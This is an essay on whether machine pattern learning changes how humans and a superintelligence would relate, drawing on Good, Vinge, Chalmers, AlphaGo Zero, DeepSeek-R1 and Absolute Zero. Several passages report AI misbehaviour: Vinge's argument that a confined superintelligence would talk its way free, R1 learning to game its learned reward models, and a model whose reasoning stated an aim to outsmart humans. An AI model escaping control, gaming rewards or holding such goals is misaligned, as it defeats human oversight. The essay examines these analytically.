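# Whether machine pattern learning changes how humans and superintelligence would relate

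## The claim, its terms and the relations it could mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technological growth, usually driven by machines smarter than people, escapes human control or prediction. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that John von Neumann had spoken of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) described the mechanism most later writers have in mind, in which machines design better machines. Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, brought the idea to more readers with *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, an essay better known as "The Coming Technological Singularity". So did the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who forecast in 2005 that people and machines would merge.

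These writers disagree about dates and outcomes, but they all expect the relation between people and machines to stop resembling the one between a toolmaker and a tool. A toolmaker knows how the tool works, decides what it is for and can see whether it did the job. Present AI systems fit this description less well, because they get most of their abilities by learning patterns from data, and some of them generate part of that data themselves. Writers on the singularity rarely ask directly whether the learning itself changes the relation or whether any sufficiently capable machine would change it.

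### The argument

Written out as steps, the claim looks like this:

1. Machines gain abilities by finding patterns, not by following rules that people wrote.
2. Learning of this kind can pass human level in most fields.
3. How people relate to a system depends on who supplies its knowledge, who sets its goals and who can check its results.
4. Therefore the relation between people and machines shifts.

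The literature seldom states all of this in one place. Good described a learning machine and a runaway growth in intelligence, then made the human position depend on a single condition. Vinge wrote at length about the human position but barely mentioned learning. The philosopher David Chalmers came closest to a formal treatment, but *The Singularity* (2010) gives the link between learning and goals only a paragraph.

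The steps also lack a premise. A spreadsheet adds better than any accountant and is still a tool, so surpassing people at a task does not by itself stop them from holding the knowledge, setting the goals or checking the results. To reach the conclusion, someone has to show that learning, or learning past the human level, takes at least one of these roles away from people.

### Rules, patterns and other terms

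Pattern recognition means assigning an input to a category or a continuation because of regularities it shares with earlier examples. Good used the example of a cow, which a person recognises on different occasions from different sets of properties that are only probable. A written rule that requires four legs, horns and an udder misses the calf, the bull and the cow lying behind a hedge, and a looser rule lets in goats. A learning system instead receives photographs that people have marked "cow" or "not cow", and nobody writes down what a cow looks like. The system guesses, and after each wrong guess a procedure slightly shifts its internal numbers to make the same mistake less likely. The magazine writer Burck (1964) reported in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* that rule-writers kept failing at such jobs because people very often do not know the basis of their own classifications.

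Pattern learning means finding regularities in data by adjusting a system's internal numbers, instead of having a person write them as rules. Self-learning is pattern learning from data the system produces itself, for example by playing against itself or by trying tasks whose results a program can check. Abduction means inventing a hypothesis that would explain an observation, as distinct from deducing consequences or generalising from cases. A system could be excellent at recognising cows in photographs without ever inventing such a hypothesis.

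A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Chalmers suggests that it would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A system that exceeds people in one field is "superhuman" in that field, which is a much weaker condition. The intelligence explosion is Good's hypothesis that machines able to design better machines would start a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in intelligence. Some writers, including Chalmers in *The Singularity: A Reply*, use "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" for the same event. It is useful to separate the terms here because people could lose control of technology without an intelligence explosion.

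Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Oversight is people's ability to check, correct and stop what an AI system does. These terms correspond roughly to who sets the goals and who can check the results in the argument above.

### Where learning could move the relation

The traditional view leaves no room for a shift in who supplies the knowledge. Burck wrote in 1964, in terms many people still use, that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of the data and program that people feed into it. More than a decade earlier, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing had described an exception. He suggested that a comparatively simple machine could become much more elaborate if given a suitable range of "experience". But he warned that a teacher could arrange the experiences so that the machine built itself into a form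 the teacher had planned, which he considered cheating, almost like hiding a man inside the machine. So we cannot tell who supplied the knowledge just from the fact that a system learned it. A system that learns from photographs that people have labelled is closer to Turing's hidden man than one that improves by playing against itself.

Chalmers thinks learning makes a difference by reducing human control over a system's goals. If programmers build a system directly around decision theory, they write its utility function, the score it assigns to outcomes, and so in effect control what it values. If the system comes out of a learning process, its final state is "not directly under our control". Chalmers thinks people still have some control over the result, because developers choose the starting state, the learning algorithm and the course of the training, and can reward some actions and not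 others.

The worry about checking is the oldest of the three. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960. He pointed out that machines often outdo people at tasks without surpassing human intelligence in any way. People may understand how a machine did its task only long after it has finished, when their criticism comes too late to matter. Speed and an unfamiliar method are enough to cause this problem, even without superintelligence, so the argument depends less on its second premise than it first appears to. Wiener had been less worried in a 1952 paper, and the computer scientist Arthur Samuel later attributed this to a belief that computers would always be severely limited. By Samuel's account, the whole view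 of how humans and machines would relate rested on an expectation about what machines could do.

Chalmers and Good both defend the second premise, that learning can pass human level in most fields. B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good replied that whoever could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. Chalmers gives a better reason. He calls a method of producing intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible. Neither is copying a brain neuron by neuron, because making the copy more exact would not make it more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, since developers can improve the algorithm and train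 for longer.

That premise is weakest in the words "most fields". Chalmers concedes that a capacity that can be used to improve itself, such as programming skill, need not improve every other capacity, and that wisdom may correlate less well with measured intelligence than calculation does. If so, people could be outclassed in some fields and still needed in others, and no single relation between humans and superintelligence would cover every field.

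### Good's docile machine

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better ones, and an intelligence explosion would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

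People often quote the passage without its last clause, as Chalmers does, though Vinge includes it. In that clause, Good has people control the machine with instructions that they get from the machine itself. They would keep their authority over it, but they would depend on it to know how to control it, and would have to trust that its instructions work. Good does not explain how anyone would make a machine docile.

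Good's machine also learns, which many summaries of the paper leave out. He expected a very large artificial neural network, educated partly by positive and negative reinforcement, so that teaching it would resemble teaching a child. Each connection would have a fixed set of possible strengths. Successful use would give it a small chance of moving up one step, and long disuse a small chance of moving down. The machine would need fluent language so that its instructor could teach it rapidly and so that it could later teach the instructor rapidly. Good gives this reversal only half a sentence, but it is the closest his paper comes to claiming that learning changes the relation between humans and the machine.

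Until such a machine existed, he thought, people and computers working in very close partnership would perform the best intellectual feats, with the computer contributing speed and accuracy and the person imagination. He thought this division of labour could change, because much of what takes imagination in an amateur chess player is routine for a master, and a machine can do routine work. By that reasoning, the human share of the partnership shrinks each time someone finds a routine way to do something that used to take imagination.

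### Vinge's denial, and his other road

Vinge thought that Good had described runaway growth in machine intelligence but missed its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's "tool", any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

Vinge argued against two ways of controlling such machines. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed confining them and using only their results. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. Vinge thought building rules into the machine would work no better, because rules strict enough to work would leave it clearly less able than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival.

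Vinge's animal analogy supports less than he claims. Developers build a learning system, choose what it learns from and reward it for good behaviour. Rabbits did none of this to humans, who had purposes of their own before any rabbit could have influenced them. Vinge partly concedes this elsewhere in the essay, where he allows that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". His argument needs a machine with its own goals, and being more intelligent than humans does not give a machine such goals. He also does not appeal to pattern learning, so his reasoning, if sound, applies equally to a superintelligence that somebody programmed line by line.

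His essay also describes ways to reach superhuman intelligence that hardly raise the question of tools. Of the four he lists, only one is a computer that becomes superhumanly intelligent on its own. The others are networks together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He calls this alternative intelligence amplification and thinks it is very likely easier to achieve than pure AI, because evolution already solved the hardest problems when it produced humans. His suggestions, practical for 1993, included tournaments open to teams of a person and a chess program, and decision aids in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user. He had hoped to find that amplification was clearly safer, but he could not. Amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite", and they would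 still have an evolutionary history that makes people see competition as deadly.

### Six relations

Chalmers describes four options for people in a world with systems above the human level: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Isolation means little or no interaction between people and these systems, perhaps because one side lives in a virtual world. Inferiority means that people share a world with the systems as the lesser party. Integration means that people become superintelligent themselves, either by enhancing their brains or by moving their minds into computers and enhancing them there.

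The list starts after the singularity, so it omits two relations people have with machines now, in which the machine is a tool or a partner. Chalmers does discuss a tool-like superhuman system, which would answer questions or carry out tasks without goals of its own. He considers it a useful first step but unstable, because he expects somebody to build systems with goals sooner or later. Examples of partnership are Good's chess player working with a computer and Vinge's team of a PhD and a good workstation. An observer can identify each of the six relations by asking who sets the goals and who can check the results.

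| Relation | Who sets the goals | Who can check and stop the system | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | People | People | The system does assigned tasks, and a person's "stop" takes effect |
| Partner | People, with proposals from the system | People, while each side corrects the other | Results get worse when either side drops out |
| Integration | Enhanced people | The same enhanced people | Nobody can say where the person ends and the machine begins |
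| Inferiority | The systems | The systems | People live among the systems, but their refusals change nothing |
| Isolation | Each side for itself | Neither side over the other | Almost no exchange in either direction |
| Extinction | The systems, if any remain | Nobody human | No people |

Some neighbouring relations in the table are hard to tell apart. A partnership can become tool use in one direction or a formality in the other. If the results would be just as good without the person, the person is no longer a partner. Inferiority can also look like mastery. In the best future Vinge could imagine, people who declined enhancement might receive "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". The systems would carry out these people's orders, and the difference would show only when the systems had reason to refuse one.

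Chalmers much prefers integration, in which people would be the machines' peers. He sees isolation as a kind of technological isolationism. He thinks inferiority may be unworkable because the machines would run so much faster, and that it could make human lives less significant even if the machines put human happiness first. He believes that matching the machines' speed in the long run probably means giving up the biological brain. To readers who doubt that an uploaded copy is the same person, this form of integration will look much like extinction.

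### Changing, worsening and having to change

The claim that the relation changes is separate from the claim that it changes for the worse. Good accepted the first but not the second. He opened his paper by declaring that human survival depends on building the ultraintelligent machine early. He valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the estimated worth of the economist J. M. Keynes to the world, but admitted that it was uncertain whether that value was positive or negative and that humanity might become redundant.

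Whether a change is for the worse also depends on the standpoint from which it is judged. Chalmers separates what is good for a given person and those they care about from what is good from a neutral standpoint. Replacing humans with other systems would plausibly be bad in the personal sense, though some would defend it in the neutral one. He adds that if Kant was right that a fully rational being is a moral one, greater intelligence might bring better values, and less intelligent beings could expect decent treatment. But he leans towards Hume's view that a being can want anything at all, however rational it is. Vinge went further and doubted that good and evil, as people now understand them, would fit the new era.

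The strongest claim is that the relation must change. Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that outlawing it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. Chalmers heard the same reasoning at the West Point military academy, where cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not block such research, for fear that a foreign power would finish it. But Chalmers attaches "absent defeaters" to every step of his own argument, and he thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or the machines themselves may decline to build the next system or may prevent others from building it. Wiener's warning was also conditional. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he agreed that machines might get the upper hand if people were not realistic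 about them, and he called the danger essentially "intellectual laziness".

Past predictions give little support to the idea that superintelligence is inevitable. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and nobody did. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

Even if a superintelligent machine were bound to arrive, its arrival would not determine which relation in the table people would have with it. Chalmers suggests, for example, giving the first advanced systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before permitting the next. Vinge argues that nobody can prevent the Singularity, but adds that people will start it and have some freedom over how. He admits that the right way to influence it may not be obvious.

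## How machines learn patterns and what people still supply

Turing warned that a teacher can hide a plan inside a machine's lessons. Finding out who supplied the knowledge therefore requires examining what the developers provided during training, what the system produced and who decided whether a result was right.

### Learning from examples

Most current systems learn with an artificial neural network, a large collection of simple connected units with adjustable numbers called weights. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, describes the method as function approximation. Developers treat the behaviour they want as a function from inputs to outputs, and training slowly adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to that function. At each step the network makes a prediction, a formula measures the error, and a procedure called gradient descent changes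 every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. For a single weight the rule is:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient of the error

The gradient is the rate at which the error rises as the weight rises. Developers choose the learning rate, a small number that controls the size of the step.

A simple cow detector might have a single weight of 0.1. It multiplies this weight by one number, such as the amount of horn visible in a photograph, to get a score. The score should be 1 for a cow and 0 for anything else. For a photograph of a cow with an input of 2, the score is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and the squared error is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. The gradient is 2 × (0.2 − 1) × 2 = −3.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0.1 − 0.1 × (−3.2) = 0.42. The same photograph now scores 0.84, and the squared error falls to about 0.03.

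The detector's next example is a goat with an input of 1. The goat scores 0.42 when it should score 0, so the gradient is 0.84 and the weight drops to 0.336. That improves the goat's score but lowers the cow's from 0.84 to 0.67. One weight cannot get both animals exactly right. Real networks have thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, and developers mix the examples together and go through them many times so the weights settle on values that work reasonably well for the whole set.

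People supplied almost everything in this example. They took the photographs, labelled them, wrote the error formula and decided that horns matter. In a large network, nobody has to choose the features, because the network receives the raw image and training finds the useful ones. Developers therefore don't know in advance which features the network will use. Erden points out that they also can't easily find out afterwards or change one part of what it learned, although engineers can do both with nearly every other machine. Developers already understand this tool less well than toolmakers usually do, even though people supplied every example.

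### AlphaGo Zero and self-play

Human examples can also limit what a system learns. The first versions of AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, began by learning to predict human experts' moves. One of these versions beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. The next year DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how it learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a reward.

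AlphaGo Zero has one neural network. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability p for each possible move and a number v that estimates how likely the player to move is to win. The weights are random at the start of training, so both outputs are useless then.

A search then improves on the network's move probabilities. Before each move of a training game, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position. At each step, it adds the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through a move to a bonus for that move, and takes the move with the highest total. The bonus is large for moves to which the network gives a high probability, and it shrinks each time the search tries them. When the simulation reaches a position new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program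 updates the averages for all the moves that led there. After the last simulation, the program counts how often it tried each move from the current position and converts the counts into a new set of probabilities, π.

These probabilities usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own, because they include looking ahead. The program plays both sides of the game with them, records the winner as z (+1 for a win and −1 for a loss, from the view of the player to move) and trains the network to reduce this error:

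error = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted result with the real one. If the network rated a player's position at 0.2 and that player won, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, the same arithmetic as for the cow. The second term compares the network's move probabilities with those from the search. If the network gave two moves equal chances and the search gave them 80% and 20%, this term is 0.69, and it would fall to 0.50 if the network matched the search. The third term discourages large weights (θ stands for all of them, and c is a small constant) to keep the network from memorising its games. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from. A new version of the network began producing the training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best.

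AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. The program then won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A second run, with a larger network, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used nearly the same algorithm but started from human games and human-designed features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

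Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to predict human moves from a database of expert games. It remained better than the self-taught network, AlphaGo Zero, at predicting what professionals would play, but AlphaGo Zero defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also learned patterns in a different order than human students do. Without being taught them, it came to play common corner sequences that professionals use, and later it preferred variations that professionals had not known. Yet it mastered "ladders", a capturing pattern that human beginners learn early, only late in training.

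Silver and Hassabis (2017), announcing the program, wrote of a long-standing ambition to reach superhuman performance "with no human input". The news site Axios put it similarly in *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). That is true of examples of play, but people supplied a good deal else:

- They gave the program the rules of Go, which it used to find the legal moves and to simulate what would follow from them.
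- They defined winning. Human scoring conventions can be unclear when a game stops before both sides have settled their borders, so the developers chose a scoring system that always gives a definite result, and they cut games off after 722 moves.
- They designed the network and the search. The network's layout matches the 19-by-19 grid and borrows from image recognition, and the training used the fact that a rotated or reflected Go board is equivalent to the original.
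- They provided the computers. Training the network took 64 graphics processors and 19 other servers, and the finished program played its matches on a machine with four of Google's own AI chips.

Much of the program's playing strength came from combining the network's learned judgement with a search procedure that people had written. The full program reached 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Without the search, the network played the move to which it gave the highest probability and reached 3,055, slightly below the first AlphaGo that beat a professional in 2015.

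Most items on the list describe Go and contain little about how to play it well. Silver and colleagues present the game-specific items as the ones someone would have to replace for the program to learn another game of the same kind. DeepMind soon did this with AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how it, too, learned its move probabilities and values entirely from games against itself. A person therefore contributes little for each new game, provided the game has exact rules and a definite winner.

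### Language models and checkable answers

A language model, by contrast, starts with as much human material as its developers can collect. In its first stage, called pretraining, it learns to predict the next word or part of a word in existing text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for one of the best-documented experiments in self-learning, trained on 14.8 trillion of these words and word parts from web pages and e-books. Its developers did not deliberately add machine-written text, but they noticed that some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models.

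Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, then tried to improve the model's reasoning without showing it any human reasoning for particular problems. For each question, the model they called R1-Zero produced 16 answers. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against test cases, and a second reward covered the required format. The training algorithm then compared each answer's reward with the average of its group:

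advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, they have the same score, so the model learns nothing from that question.

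R1-Zero produced 512 answers per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in total, roughly as many as the games in AlphaGo Zero's first run. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the developers took the most common of several answers. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project as a case study, gives 71.0% rather than the report's 77.9%, but the gain is large on either figure. The answers also became longer, with more checking of earlier steps and more alternative approaches, although nobody had rewarded those habits directly.

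R1-Zero depended on people far more than AlphaGo Zero did. AlphaGo Zero started as a random network, whereas R1-Zero started as a model already trained on a vast amount of human mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues say that this training let the model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. Most of the questions also came from people. For the reasoning tasks, the developers collected 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic problems, some of them written by a program. They conclude that success depends on hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power, and that large-scale human annotation is not the key, though people or their institutions supplied all three requirements.

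Some of the checks depended partly on human work. The programming sites from which DeepSeek took contest problems did not publish their original tests, so an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate new ones. The developers then used submissions already known to be correct to find and discard the wrong tests.

R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read, sometimes mixing English and Chinese within a single line. To produce the public model, R1, the developers had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style, gave the results to another model as examples to imitate, and had people check that model's output. They also rewarded R1 for staying in one language, which slightly reduced its performance. They warn that the vivid first-person reasoning users see mostly reflects DeepSeek's choices and should not count as evidence of human-like intelligence. Annotators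 partly shaped R1's style of thinking, so it is an unreliable sign of what a machine becomes when left to itself.

### A model that sets its own exercises

R1-Zero still needed a supply of questions. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed that need as well. One reason they give is that human-made tasks might offer a superintelligent system little to learn from.

In one paper's experiment, a single language model both invents programming exercises and solves them. Each exercise consists of a program, an input and an output. In a deduction task, the model gets the program and the input and has to predict the output. In an abduction task, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that fits. In an induction task, it gets some inputs and outputs with a short description and has to write the program. The paper's "abduction" is much narrower than inventing a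 hypothesis to explain an observation, because the model is given the program that explains the output. The induction task comes closer, though the model has a description to guide it.

A Python interpreter, the software that runs Python programs, checks that each invented exercise works and each solution is right. The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct solution. For inventing an exercise, its reward is 1 minus its average success rate on that exercise, or zero if it always succeeds or always fails. An exercise it solves one time in four gives a reward of 0.75. The formula therefore gives the highest rewards for exercises the model solves only rarely, although Zhao and colleagues say they want to reward moderate difficulty.

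Their best model with seven billion parameters averaged 50.4 across coding and mathematics tests, up from 40.2 before this training. The strongest comparable model, trained on 57,000 curated examples, averaged 48.6. This is a notable result for a system trained without curated questions, but it scored only 39.1 in mathematics, while the best model trained on human mathematics problems scored 45.8. When the starting model was Llama 3.1-8B, training on curated problems produced the larger gain. And when the researchers stopped training the model to invent better exercises and trained it only to solve them, the overall score of the version they tested fell only from 46.8 to 45.4. There is therefore little evidence that most of the improvement came from learning to invent better exercises, the most novel part of the method.

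"Zero data" also leaves out much of what the experiment relied on. It began with a pretrained language model, and the version that had already been trained on more code ended up stronger. The researchers chose the three kinds of task, wrote the reward formulas and the prompts, banned programs that used certain risky software packages, and ran each program twice to check that it gave the same output. They also supplied one example, a program that returns its input, but say the model could have started without it.

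During the Llama run, the model once wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One such sentence does not show that the model has this aim, particularly since it was trained on a great deal of human writing about machines. Zhao and colleagues still treat it as a reason for caution. Although they elsewhere describe the approach as improvement without human intervention, they conclude that it needs oversight and that they have not worked out how to manage such a system safely.

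### The "era of experience"

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, expect this kind of training to become dominant. They argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people can make a system competent in many fields but probably cannot make it superhuman in the important ones. Developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system, and no human text contains a theorem that nobody has proved yet. Further progress therefore needs data that improves as the system does, which the system's own experience provides. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by working with software that checks each proof.

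Silver and Sutton expect future systems to differ from chatbots in four ways. These systems would learn over months or years instead of handling separate conversations. They would act through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as through text. Their reasoning need not resemble human thought, and they would test their ideas against observations. Their rewards would come from the measured consequences of their actions. At present, an expert often judges an AI system's suggestion before anyone has tried it, so the system cannot learn a strategy whose value the expert doesn't recognize. For a cake recipe, for example, Silver and Sutton would have a person eat the cake and report how it tasted instead of asking an expert to judge the recipe.

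Silver and Sutton recognise that a single measurement makes a poor goal for a general assistant. They propose a second neural network that would turn a user's broad request into a reward. For the request "improve my fitness", the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The system would optimise these measurements, and the user's later feedback on how satisfied they were would adjust which ones counted and how they were combined. Silver and Sutton expect that a little feedback from people could then guide a great deal of learning that the system does by itself. People would stay in charge of goals, but through a learned model of what they want, which raises the separate question of whether the learned goal matches the intended one.

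One problem for this plan is memory. Erden, who is not replying to Silver and Sutton, argues that present networks destroy old knowledge when they learn something new. For example, if the cow detector saw ten goats in a row after its first lesson, its weight would fall from 0.42 to about 0.045, and the cow would score 0.09. This would happen because nothing in those ten lessons rewarded recognizing cows. Developers can mix old examples into new lessons, but Erden considers this impractical over a long life because the store of old examples keeps growing.

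He overstates the case in calling current methods completely incapable of integrating new knowledge. AlphaGo Zero trained on positions drawn from its latest 500,000 games and, by its developers' account, did not suffer from this kind of forgetting. But the rules of Go stayed the same. A household or laboratory assistant that learned for years would meet new tasks and changing conditions, and success at Go is little evidence that the same remedy would work there.

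Another problem is moving from games to ordinary life. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier self-taught systems did not manage this, because games have exact rewards and the world mostly does not. They answer that the world is full of measurements, such as costs, exam results, sales and energy use. But being able to measure something is much easier than being able to check success. The result of a Go game settles who won, but a Spanish exam result is only evidence that someone can speak Spanish, and a tutor could raise it by drilling the student on past papers. Users might correct this through feedback, but only if they notice it. Silver and Sutton admit that their method, like goal-setting between people, offers no guarantee of perfect alignment.

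Experience is also slow to collect outside a computer. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in three days because a simulated move took less than half a second. A drug trial takes as long as the body needs to respond, and Silver and Sutton suggest that such delays may naturally slow self-improvement. They also say that systems that act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret.

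Their forecast has attracted large investments. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), a March post on a personal website, Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with a first funding round reportedly worth about a billion dollars. This shows that investors find the idea plausible. Only results from such systems could show whether they can learn usefully from years of open-ended experience.

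### From "no human examples" to "no human role"

| Method | Who supplies the rules or tasks | Who supplies the examples | Who sets the goal | What checks each result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled photographs | People | People | People | Labels that people wrote |
| AlphaGo Zero | People | The program, by playing itself | People | A scoring rule that people chose |
| Pretraining on text | Developers choose next-word prediction | People, as writers of the text | Developers | The next word in the text |
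| R1-Zero | Developers collect the questions | People first, then the model through its own answers | Developers | Known answers and test cases |
| Absolute Zero | Researchers fix the types of task, and the model writes the tasks | People first, then the model | Researchers, through the reward formulas | A Python interpreter |
| Silver and Sutton's proposal | Users and the environment | Mostly the system, through experience | Users, through a learned reward | Measurements and users' reports |

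People appear in every row of the columns for who sets the goals and who can check the results. The argument for a changed relation depends on those columns as well as the column for examples, which changes most from row to row and, read alone, could suggest that people are dropping out of machine learning. AlphaGo Zero learned a great deal about how to win from millions of games against itself, but its developers at DeepMind had decided that it should try to win. If they had reversed the score in training, so that losing counted as winning, the same method would have trained an expert at losing.

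A defender of the inference could reply that this human contribution is tiny. The rules of Go fit on a page, and nobody at DeepMind had to judge any of the 29 million games. That is a fair description, and it does mark a change from training on labelled photographs, where people judge every example. With self-play, people write down once what counts as success, and a program applies it from then on. They influence the goal as strongly as before, but they have to do so in advance, and they see far less of what happens afterwards. A mistake in the definition of success affects all of the training, whereas a wrong label affects one photograph.

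An automatic check can also cover less than people assume. R1-Zero's reward depended on the final answer and the format, so faulty reasoning that reached the right number earned as much as a sound argument. The developers left mathematical proofs out of the training data because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. They also tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, but *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports that they gave this up because it is hard to say what counts as a step and whether an intermediate step is right, and because models learned to exploit the judge. Better checks can let machines learn from more kinds of work. AlphaProof could learn from proofs because it wrote them in a formal language that software can verify line by line.

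No such software exists for much of what people do. Guo and colleagues give writing as an example of a task where a dependable reward is hard to construct. For R1, they used human annotation to create examples for such tasks. For helpfulness, they trained a model to predict which of two answers is better, using 66,000 comparisons judged by another DeepSeek model. For safety, they trained a second model on 106,000 responses labelled safe or unsafe under guidelines set beforehand. They used these learned rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training taught R1 to score well on them without giving better answers.

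Guo and colleagues expect machines to surpass people at any task, however hard, whose results a program can reliably check, and to advance less surely elsewhere. If they are right, self-learning supports the claim that machines can pass human level in most fields only to the extent that most fields have such checks. Mathematics with formal proofs and programming with good tests have them, but no program can reliably check whether an essay is honest, whether a treatment is worth its side effects or whether a law is fair. More measurement would not settle some of these questions, because people disagree about what a good answer is. In such fields somebody still has to judge the results case by case, or choose whose judgements a machine should learn to predict.

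## The argument that people and machines will merge

In each of these kinds of training, people and the learning system are separate, so someone outside the system has to set its goal and judge its results. Kurzweil expects this separation to end. He thinks the human brain is a pattern learner and computers now learn in much the same way, so engineers will be able to join the two. Chalmers calls this outcome integration and reaches it by asking what people could do about superior machines. Kurzweil's argument rests on a theory of how brains and machines learn, so pattern learning matters far more to it than to Good's or Vinge's.

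### From a letter's crossbar to the cloud

Kurzweil presented the brain theory in his 2012 book *How to Create a Mind*, which a magazine excerpted as *How to Make a Mind* (2013), and brought the forecast up to date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Written out as steps, his argument is roughly this:

1. The neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, consists of about 300 million copies of one kind of module, and each module can learn and recognise a pattern.
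2. Experience arranges the modules in a hierarchy, and this hierarchy does our thinking.
3. A computer can run the same kind of hierarchy.
4. The skull limits how many modules a person has, so connecting artificial ones to the upper levels would extend the person's thinking.
5. Engineers will build that connection in the 2030s.
6. The artificial part will belong to the person, which makes AI an extension of people and not a competitor.

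His usual example is reading a word. In a 2014 TED talk, *Get Ready for Hybrid Thinking*, he begins with modules that respond only to the crossbar of a capital A. When one detects a crossbar, it sends a strong signal to a module at the next level, which combines it with signals for the slanting strokes and responds to the whole letter. One level higher, a module responds to the letters A, P, P, L and E in that order.

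Signals also travel down. After A, P, P and L, the APPLE module signals the E modules that an E is likely, and they lower their thresholds. Suppose an E module normally responds when the strokes match an E at 0.7 or better on a scale from 0 to 1. A smudged letter that matches at only 0.5 would not normally register as an E, but if the signal from above lowers the threshold to 0.4, it does, and the reader sees APPLE. The reader will be wrong if the word was APPLY. People do misread words in this way, which counts in favour of the theory, although any theory in which expectations affect perception predicts the same thing.

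Kurzweil says that about five levels further up, a module combines a fabric, a voice and a perfume to recognize that his wife has entered the room. He places modules for irony and beauty ten levels above that. He thinks these are no more complicated than the crossbar modules, and that the complexity lies in the hierarchy beneath them.

If that is right, making a person more intelligent is largely a matter of adding modules. Kurzweil says that 300 million is as many as evolution could fit in the skull, whereas a digital neocortex, most of it in the cloud, could have billions or trillions. It could also share a skill with every other digital neocortex as soon as it learned it. He expects nanobots, microscopic robots that do not yet exist, to swim through the capillaries to the brain and make the connection, according to Business Standard's *Robots in your veins*. MIT Sloan reports a fairly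 modest version, in which the external neocortex more than triples a person's modules. *The Singularity Is Nearer* predicts that the artificial part will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part when the link first arrives, and that by 2045 it will have extended the mind "many millions-fold".

### One method for the whole neocortex

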